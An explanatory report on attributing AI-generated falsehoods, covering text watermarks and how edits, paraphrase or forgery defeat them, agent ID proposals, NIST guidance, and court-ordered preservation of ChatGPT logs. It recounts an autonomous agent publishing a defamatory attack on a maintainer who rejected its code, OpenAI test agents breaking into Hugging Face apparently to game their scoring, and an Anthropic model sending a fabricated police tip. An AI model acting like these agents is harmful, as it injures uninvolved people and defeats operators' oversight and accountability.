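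Few people can use the detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* quotes OpenAI as saying that the technology's limitations contributed to this decision. These restrictions may prevent misuse by people who would treat a result as proof. But someone like Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement, would probably need a journalist or a court order to have a text checked.

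Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a provider marks its output at all. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He asked the model to write a sentence containing a number and then choose a word from a short list. If the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the choice should vary with the number, in the same way across different sentences. An established version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, whose output Anthropic said it had marked.

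Desyatirikov then redesigned the test around 40-digit numbers that differed only in their last digit. The average share of Fable's answers that used its most common word varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. The planned verdict was still inconclusive because Fable had refused some numbers much more often than others. An unmarked open model later showed a range of 59 points.

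More persuasive evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added marks to the two older models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5's range rose from 12 points to 47, with much the same pattern as Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark with keys shared between models is the most plausible explanation, but says only the provider's detector can confirm that a response carries the mark. If the models do share keys, that detector may be able to identify a text as Claude's without showing which version wrote it.

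*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that when watermarking systems can't be independently checked, it is rational for users to assume the worst about them. The lack of outside checks is also a problem in a legal dispute, because the company that holds the key may be the defendant. A court would then need supervised access to the detector or a neutral organisation to run it.

### Short, edited and translated text

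OpenAI's tests of textGrain show how quickly detection deteriorates outside ideal conditions. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, reports results for a detector designed to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake:

| Passage | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited psychology answers | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited psychology answers | about 95% |
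| 400 tokens, separate editing test, before changes | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, up to 25% replaced | 17% |

A few edits do so much damage because each token's place in the pattern depends on the tokens before it. If a green-list mark uses the previous four tokens, as SynthID-Text does, changing one token can spoil the evidence at five positions. Randomly changing 10% of the tokens then leaves about 59% of positions intact (0.9⁵). In the earlier example, this reduces the surplus of 30 green tokens to about 18 and z from 4.2 to 2.5. Changing 25% of the tokens reduces z to about 1, which is common in unmarked text.

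Paraphrasing changes the order and structure of sentences as well as their words. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing by another language model weakens SynthID-Text, and Anthropic says a complete rewrite will remove its mark. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that their detectors may miss marks in translated text. A translation by Claude, however, carries Claude's mark, because Claude generated every word. A false paragraph that ChatGPT wrote in English and Claude translated into French would therefore point to Anthropic.

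Very short text is hard to trace even when nobody has changed it. A sentence with 20 green tokens out of 30 has about the same proportion of green tokens as the 200-token example, but roughly one in 20 unmarked sentences of that length would have at least as many by chance. The chatbot answer that misled Jake Moffatt about Air Canada's fares concerned a rule that fits in a sentence or two, so a watermark would probably not have identified the model behind it.

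Lowering the threshold would catch more short passages but produce more false alarms. At OpenAI's 1% false-alarm rate, a detector would flag about 100,000 of every ten million unmarked texts. The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common marked text is. Suppose 100 passages in a collection of 10,000 carry a mark, and the detector finds 80 of them. It will also flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the passages it flags will be unmarked. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for studying how AI text spreads, but it's far too high for accusing the source of one paragraph without other evidence.

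### Removal and imitation

People can remove watermarks deliberately as well as by accident. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, state that strong watermarking is impossible against someone who adapts their changes to remove the mark. They propose certifying a marking system before release, recalibrating it afterwards, and having the detector issue signed reports. A signed report would at least preserve the detector's result for a later dispute.

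People can also forge a mark in text that the provider's system did not generate. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text and similar marks are vulnerable to this. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes how difficult a mark is to learn and forge among its criteria for reliability.

Imitating a watermark may damage accountability more than removing one, because it can pin a false statement on a provider that did not generate it, whereas removal leaves the source unknown. If someone fabricated an accusation against a politician and added an imitation of Claude's watermark, Anthropic's own detector would support the claim that Claude wrote it. Anthropic could search its logs, but finding no match would not prove much if it routinely deleted old conversations. A provider could also exploit this uncertainty by claiming that the watermark on a false statement its system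 did generate was an imitation.

A genuine mark can also mislead. If marks survive light editing, someone could delete the word "not" from one sentence of a long, accurate answer, and the text would probably still carry the mark even though the editor introduced the falsehood. Making a mark more resistant to editing increases this risk. The signed transcripts that Xing and colleagues designed could show whether the original answer contained "not", if somebody had kept one.

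Ordinary use can cause similar confusion even when nobody intends to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could put Claude's mark on its own draft by asking Claude to tidy or translate it. Anthropic says light proofreading often leaves too few of Claude's choices for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the mark throughout. If the press office's draft contained a lie, a positive result would show that Claude had probably handled the text, not that it had invented the claim. Anthropic also says the mark does not affect who is legally responsible for the text. A positive result is a good reason to ask the provider for its records, but not enough to find the provider at fault.

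### Unmarked models, and marks on true statements

Anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer controls how it chooses words, and can leave out the watermarking step. Dathathri and colleagues say watermarking is difficult to enforce on such models. Watermarking also requires the cooperation of every company that offers a chatbot, and one company's detector cannot recognise marks made with another's key. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text, which may have come from an unmarked model or from a marked one whose output somebody edited.

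People determined to deceive have the most reason to choose a model that doesn't watermark its output. Watermarks are more likely to help trace false statements from people who had no plan to hide the source, such as an employee who pastes a chatbot's invented statistic into a report. Tracing these statements could still be useful, because they are probably common and the provider may be able to correct the system that produced them.

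But somebody first has to suspect that the statistic is wrong. SynthID-Text chooses words by secret scores that have nothing to do with accuracy, so true and false statements carry the same mark, and a platform that scanned every post for marks would still not know which posts contained a falsehood. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that OpenAI likewise warns against using textGrain to verify accuracy.

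## An agent with an unknown operator, and proposals for agent identifiers

On 11 February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected code it submitted to matplotlib. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent openly identified itself as an AI, so readers did not need a watermark to tell that a machine had written the post. But only the operator knew who was running the agent, and Shambaugh had no practical way to find out.

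### The rejected code and the attack

The agent used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) describes how it opened a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code, in response to a task that matplotlib had labelled "Good first issue". The change was meant to make the code slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had set the task aside to teach new programmers, and that writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the change was too fragile to be worth making.

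The agent replied with a link to its blog. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the first of Shambaugh's four posts about the affair, which includes long extracts from the attack. The agent claimed that Shambaugh closed the request because a capable AI threatened him and he wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". It used his record of contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy and drew on personal information from elsewhere on the web. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), the agent listed next steps, including appealing to other maintainers and documenting future incidents. It later apologised, but the attack stayed online.

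A court might treat much of this as opinion, since it concerns Shambaugh's motives. The agent fares worse under the standard of negligent falsehood, because it stated his feelings as fact without good evidence. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is an informal count by the person under attack, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers.

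Another AI system produced false statements about Shambaugh in the same week. An article about the story on the news site Ars Technica attributed several quotations to him that he had never written. His website blocks AI tools from reading it, so he suspects that a chatbot failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes instead. He objected in public, and the site withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh's third post, which the AI Incident Database also reproduces, cites this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame. The error was also easy for him to notice because the quotes were attributed to him.

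The first two of the five links between a falsehood and a penalty were easily established for the agent's attack, because the post was public and the agent itself drew the victim's attention to it. The link that failed was attribution.

### What the activity data showed

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to the tools on a computer and lets it work unsupervised for days. Each agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Nobody has to register to run one. Shambaugh wrote that it is in practice impossible to find out whose computer a given agent runs on.

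He asked for help with forensics, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had worked continuously from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, acting at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour run. No person keeps that up without sleep, so the data are good evidence that software was running the account.

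They are much weaker evidence about who was behind the attack. An operator could have typed one instruction in the seventh hour and then gone to sleep. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which can hint at where someone lives. But the agent was mostly responding to other people, so the pattern seemed to reflect when American GitHub users are active.

The agent's own comments did not help identify its operator. In one, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers, but it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to trust the comment much.

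### The operator's anonymous account

Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator posted an unsigned statement on its blog. Shambaugh's fourth post, copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes the statement and examines it in detail. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the operator's system. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

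According to the statement, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator supervised the agent day to day with messages of five to ten words, such as an instruction to answer comments without asking first. When the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as apologizing if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. The statement did not explain why the agent had kept running for those six days.

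The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so whoever wrote it could post there. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to prove it similarly, by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts. Such a test shows that someone controls an account without revealing their name.

Almost everything else in the statement is unverified, including the isolated machine, the rotation among providers and the hands-off supervision. The SOUL.md file that the operator published matched a version the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but one person could have written both. The operator also had an obvious interest in appearing uninvolved.

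Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one informed person's judgments, and he lists evidence on each side. For example, the two long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours.

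Even if the agent acted alone, the source of its combativeness is unclear. SOUL.md contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others seem machine-written, and OpenClaw's default file includes text encouraging agents to edit it. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared. A dated history of the file could have shown whether the operator wrote the instructions or failed to notice the agent writing them. Shambaugh asked for that history, and an audit trail of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose for companies would have contained it.

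The rotation among providers, if it happened, would also weaken any scheme that relies on conversation logs. Each request to a model normally includes the agent's standing instructions and recent context, so the provider whose model wrote the attack probably received a copy of SOUL.md. But outsiders did not know which provider that was, and the other companies would have had only fragments. An open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, could have left no provider log. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify such models without the developer's oversight, and that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by less than a year.

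GitHub presumably had an email address and connection records for the account, and a court might have ordered it to disclose them. Shambaugh chose not to publish the clues he had found about the operator's location and background because he did not want a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database lists the responsible party as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun".

### An identifier for each instance

Two years before the attack, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of an AI system have its own ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number that can be used to look up its maintenance and accident history. Naming the model would not be enough, because an attacker may have hijacked only one of its instances.

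An ID in this proposal has two parts. The *identifier* is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The *attributes* are any useful facts about the instance, either stored in the ID or linked from it. They might include the name of the deployer, safety test results, the system prompt, or previous incidents. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes: the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to related instances.

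These links are meant for agents that create other agents. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts several sub-agents with different deployers. The telephone company records each caller's ID, which links to the agent that created that caller. When victims complain, the police can trace a single call back to the original agent and, through its deployer, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could perhaps do this already by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A user could also break the chain by manually copying the first agent's instructions into a new instance.

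Different people could see different attributes. A website might learn that a deployer had checked the user's identity, but only certain authorities could see the user's name. Chan and colleagues call this selective disclosure and warn that it is hard to enforce, because anyone who legitimately receives the name can pass it on.

An ID is useful only if the person reading it has reason to believe it. Suppose a company hosts an agent and issues its ID, and the agent presents that ID to GitHub. Chan and colleagues list four conditions for GitHub to trust what it receives:

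1. The ID has not changed since the company created it. The threat here is *tampering*, in which someone alters the ID on its way to GitHub, for instance to remove a past incident. Ordinary encrypted web connections already prevent this.
2. The company named as the author did create it. In *ID spoofing*, an attacker makes up an ID and puts the company's name on it. A digital signature would expose the forgery.
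3. The ID belongs to the instance presenting it. In *instance spoofing*, an attacker takes a genuine ID from a well-behaved agent and attaches it to another one. To prevent this, the system has to bind the ID to the agent's individual outputs, which existing standards for recording the origin of digital content could help with.
4. GitHub trusts the company.

Chan and colleagues call an ID system verifiable if it withstands all three threats. They leave the fourth condition to later work, though a dishonest or careless issuer could undo the other three. Even an honest issuer can attach wrong information to an ID. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the safety document it published with the first version.

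Instance spoofing is the most worrying threat in disputes over false statements because it could make an innocent person appear to be the source. If MJ Rathbun had presented another user's ID, Shambaugh might have blamed a stranger who lacked the expertise to show what had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues say investigators should not treat an ID alone as conclusive evidence.

### Linking an agent to a person

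An instance ID need not name anyone. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a separate step, *identity binding*, in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to car registration, where passers-by can read a number plate but need access to the register to find the owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only under set conditions, as internet service providers can in criminal investigations.

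The intermediary would have to be competent as well as trusted. The paper cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often did not perform the checks it claimed. One analysis found that sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes credentials that could link an agent to the person it acts for. A user signs a digital document that permits a particular agent to do particular things. A website that receives the document can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one site with an account from another.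 It is meant to work for agents on a user's own computer as well as those that a company hosts.

How useful such a credential is for accountability depends on the identity behind it. South and colleagues would allow anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity. An operator could therefore satisfy the protocol with a new email address created for the agent, and a victim would learn almost nothing from it about who the operator is.

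Chains of agents are a further difficulty. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 standards, papers and industry reports and found that OAuth handles delegation from a person to an agent well, but has no established way to verify a longer chain in which that agent passes the task to a second agent and the second to a third. Permissions should narrow at each step so that no sub-agent can do something the person never authorised. According to figures cited in the paper, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% let agents share access keys, which may leave an organisation unable to tell its own agents apart.

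Websites can ask for less than a full credential. They can ask the agent's software to sign each web request, which shows that the same keyholder sent two requests but does not by itself reveal who the keyholder is. They can also just require agents to disclose that they are AI. MJ Rathbun already did so, and from this Shambaugh could tell that no angry human stalker had written the post, but not who was responsible for it.

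### NIST's plans for agent identity

The main American effort to put such ideas into practice is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists largely of questions. NIST asks what information an agent's identity needs to include, whether that identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, whether agents should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisations, and how to enforce such a tie.

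NIST received more than 600 responses and published two blog posts later in the year. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the August post, NIST warns that when people lend agents their own passwords, it becomes hard to tell who performed an action. Agents that run on a local machine with all of the user's permissions cause the same confusion, and an organisation may struggle to track them in a central register. NIST also doubts that human approval solves the problem. If an agent constantly asks for permission, people start to click yes without reading, and their approval is then weak evidence of what they meant to authorise.

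The second post, in October, set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot change. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide.

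Shambaugh lacked what the tracing principle describes, a way to link an agent to whoever launched it. But NIST is writing guidance for organisations that want to keep their agents under control. According to the account on the blog, MJ Rathbun's operator had set it up so that no company could see everything the agent was doing, and voluntary guidance would probably not have changed that.

### Would an ID have led to the operator?

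Several identifiers could have been attached to MJ Rathbun, and they would have led to different places:

| Identifier | Where it would have led | Who would have had to require it |
|---|---|---|
| ID from each model provider | A customer account at one of several companies, if the operator's software passed the ID on | The providers, and GitHub as the service receiving it |
| Signed requests with a key the operator made | Other posts signed with the same key | GitHub |
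| Delegation credential linked to an email address | An email address, possibly one created for the agent | GitHub |
| Delegation credential linked to a verified legal identity | The operator, unless someone else had lent the credential | GitHub, by choice or because a law obliged it |

The first row covers IDs that deployers assign to the instances they run, the kind that Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out in most detail. Their paper identifies a gap in these IDs' coverage. If a user runs a program that combines answers from two companies' models, each company sees only its own part and cannot detect the larger system. By the operator's account, MJ Rathbun was such a system. Each provider could have issued a valid ID for its own part without knowing about the blog, and the operator could have deleted the IDs before anything reached GitHub.

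An ID requirement would therefore have had to come from the service where the agent acted. GitHub was well placed to impose one, since it hosted both the pull request and the blog. Matplotlib could have required an ID before considering code, but that would not have covered a post on the agent's own site. GitHub would also have needed a way to recognise agents. MJ Rathbun said it was an AI agent, but an operator who expected trouble could have registered the account as a person. GitHub would then have had to detect the deception from the account's behaviour or check the identity of every user, including millions who have nothing to do with AI.

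Running the agent on the operator's own hardware makes little difference to such a rule, because GitHub can refuse any request without a credential. It is less clear who would issue the credential when no company is responsible for the agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. A service that was equally free and easy to use would keep self-run agents from being locked out. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, so a direct copy for agents would confirm that two posts came from the same agent and still leave the operator anonymous.

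The operator could also have moved the blog to a host that did not ask for identification. The attack might then have reached fewer people, because the agent could not have linked to it in a GitHub discussion. ID rules on large platforms can limit an unidentified agent's audience without stopping it from publishing.

### Redress, anonymity and exclusion

Shambaugh called for rules on AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability that platforms would have to enforce. His main argument is that a malicious person who could once ruin only a few lives at a time could attack thousands of people with a hundred agents. He also thinks most targets would have none of the advantages he had. He understood how such agents worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours that day writing a reply.

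Agent identifiers also create risks for people who use agents, most of whom will never defame anyone. A register that links agents to names can leak, and a government can force its keeper to disclose it. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that weaker anonymity could expose people to threats and discourage whistleblowing. An employee who used an agent to publish evidence of fraud would need the same anonymity that MJ Rathbun's operator had. Even an ID without a name can be used to track people. If a personal assistant presents the same ID to every shop, newspaper and clinic, they can combine their records about its user, as advertisers do with cookies. Attackers could also use the ID to pick out valuable targets.

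Agent IDs could also exclude people over time. Once most agents carry IDs, services may stop dealing with those that don't, and people will have to accept the scheme even if they object to it. If the IDs include information about users, services could rank users by it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that honest people could then lose access because of a trait that only correlates with fraud. They recommend limited experiments in settings where an agent can do serious harm, such as by making large payments or contacting people, and would let services slow down agents without IDs instead of banning them.

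An agent that publishes accusations against a named person arguably belongs among those settings, though a rule for it would be awkward to justify. Humans can publish anonymous attacks on free blogs without showing identification, so a strict rule for agents would treat the same words differently depending on whether a human or an agent wrote them. One reasonable ground for the difference is that a person can launch many more attacks with agents, but this is less persuasive when someone runs a single agent and reads every post.

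Shambaugh asked which model the agent ran on and what its SOUL.md contained, and offered to accept an anonymous reply. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down. An ID that gave a working address for complaints, even without the operator's name, could have let a willing operator meet those requests within hours. A complaint sent there would also have made it harder for the operator to claim ignorance, as the Munich publisher's complaint did for Google.

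Such an address would not have made an unwilling operator pay compensation. To get it, Shambaugh would have needed an intermediary that knew the operator's name and a court willing to order its release. This is a good reason to set the conditions for disclosure in advance. Requiring proof of a plausible legal claim would protect a whistleblower better than giving every offended reader a right to the name. It might also have protected MJ Rathbun's operator, because much of the post was speculation about motives.

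Like watermarks, IDs should work better on careless operators than on determined ones, who can pose as ordinary users, borrow a credential, or publish somewhere with no rules. If Shambaugh's odds are about right, the operator of MJ Rathbun was probably careless about what the agent wrote. The operator also used separate accounts and rotated providers, which suggests more care about staying anonymous, although the aim may have been to protect personal data from an unpredictable program.

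### When the operator holds the records

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was far larger, but investigators had much less trouble attributing it. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

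OpenAI held the records, so outsiders could later study what the agents had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. Shambaugh had only one account's public activity to go on for MJ Rathbun, a single agent, and could only estimate the odds that a human had ordered its attack.

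An agent identifier would have added little for OpenAI once it recognised the agents as its own. It might have helped Hugging Face identify the operator during the attack, instead of waiting for the operator to come forward. But agents breaking into a system may not present a valid identifier, so the victim would still need its own logs.

An operator may keep good records that nobody reads. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, lists delays in other incidents from 2026. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a system there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and by Anthropic's account it went undetected for 72 days.

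The article recommends that organisations keep their own logs beyond the agent's reach and treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than as evidence. Mitiga has an interest in that advice because it sells security services, but the case of the agent that claimed to have deployed itself gives it fair support. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary federal practices from October 2026 for handling incidents in training and testing, including watching for unexpected activity and notifying the government. The false tip to the police had a known source and an operator able to pay, but it went unchallenged for more than two months because nobody had noticed it.

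## The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations, and the privacy limits of logging

A provider that records its chatbot's statements necessarily records much of what users write too. Evans and colleagues proposed recording AI statements so that an adjudicator could examine them, and suggested that software might read the records. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered that ChatGPT conversations be preserved, which is close to the recording they proposed, although the lawsuit was about copyright.

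The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the court later combined its case with those of other newspapers and authors. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces some of it. To prove the second claim, they needed to see ChatGPT's answers, most of which were in conversations with people who had nothing to do with the case.

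### An order to keep deleted conversations

The plaintiffs complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting output logs, its records of prompts and answers. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve them all, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not committed to doing so, and the plaintiffs had given her reason to think that a significant number of conversations had been deleted. In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

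In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. It also argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang was not persuaded. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did that, the remaining conversations would understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him as calling it a "permissible inference" that some infringing users would want their chats deleted.

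Deletion would also distort a search for false statements, though the direction is harder to predict. A user who got a chatbot to accuse a neighbour has a reason to delete the conversation, while one who lost money on bad advice has a reason to keep it.

Wang told a hearing in May that the order was "not forever", Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. That autumn, the two sides agreed to end it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already segregated, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving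 logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites.

The domain list affects the privacy of far fewer people than the original order did. A court dealing with false statements could also limit its preservation order, for instance to the logs of one company's customer-service chatbot after a run of complaints. But it would need to know which logs to preserve, and the plaintiffs could name those domains only because they already suspected them.

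### The fight over 20 million conversations

The preserved logs were hard to search. In a December 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every conversation that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of them.

The parties therefore argued about a sample. The plaintiffs proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which they picked from a list that did not include the conversations' text. OpenAI began removing identifying details. In October 2025 the plaintiffs asked for the whole sample, but OpenAI proposed to search it and hand over only the conversations connected with the plaintiffs' work. It would use search terms and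 *n-gram matching*, which looks for runs of words that two texts share. Automatic classifiers would supply general statistics about the rest. The plaintiffs estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be directly relevant, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that even those with no copied text could bear on OpenAI's defence of *fair use*, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. Because he was reviewing a magistrate's decision, he had to decide whether she had clearly erred. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator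 must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

OpenAI had relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in which an appeals court stopped the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company (quoted in Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). That reasoning fits conversations that users left in their accounts. It would fit much less well if a court ordered OpenAI to produce chats that users had deleted and the company had kept only because Wang told it to.

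### Testing the three safeguards

Stein was satisfied that users were protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits who can use the material and for what.

A smaller sample protects occasional ChatGPT users better than daily users. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and 20 million were chosen at random, each conversation would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, but a person with 1,000 conversations would have had a 63% chance that at least one of theirs was included. The limit was also soon raised. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*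 (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered" and adds that the parties had yet to discuss the privacy guardrails. The total of 108 million is close to the 120 million that the plaintiffs had originally requested.

De-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI's witnesses swore that the process was not designed to remove private information that is not identifying, such as medical details, finances or a company's source code. Together, such details can identify a person. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary on Wang's order, argues that even readers who want the newspapers to win should be alarmed by her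 faith in anonymisation.

De-identification may also have removed too much. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises filings in which the plaintiffs alleged that billions of redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and journalists and made the logs hard to search. This problem would be worse in a defamation case. If ChatGPT's false accusation against Mark Walters had been in the sample, de-identification might have left a record that an unnamed man had embezzled money from an unnamed foundation. Investigators looking for false statements about a person would have to search the logs before anyone removed the names, when the privacy risk is greatest.

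The protective order is probably the strongest of the three against deliberate misuse, since it binds lawyers and experts whom the judge can identify and punish, but it does little against theft or an accidental leak. It also takes effect only once strangers have the conversations, which is why the appeals court in *Rajaratnam* had held that a protective order was not enough. OpenAI pointed out that its users had no opportunity to object, and that the court had let the Times withhold its own staff's chatbot logs, which contained the same kind of private but non-identifying material.

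OpenAI's concern for its users coincided with its interest in producing less evidence. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction the company for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accused it of deleting conversation logs and concealing its search tools for two years. In August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misstating what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Whoever is right, the dispute shows why a claimant might not want the defendant to run the search and report the results.

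### How far a copyright case applies to falsehoods

The litigation is good evidence that a very large provider can keep deleted conversations for months if a court orders it to, and that a court will order it to hand over a sample. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment.

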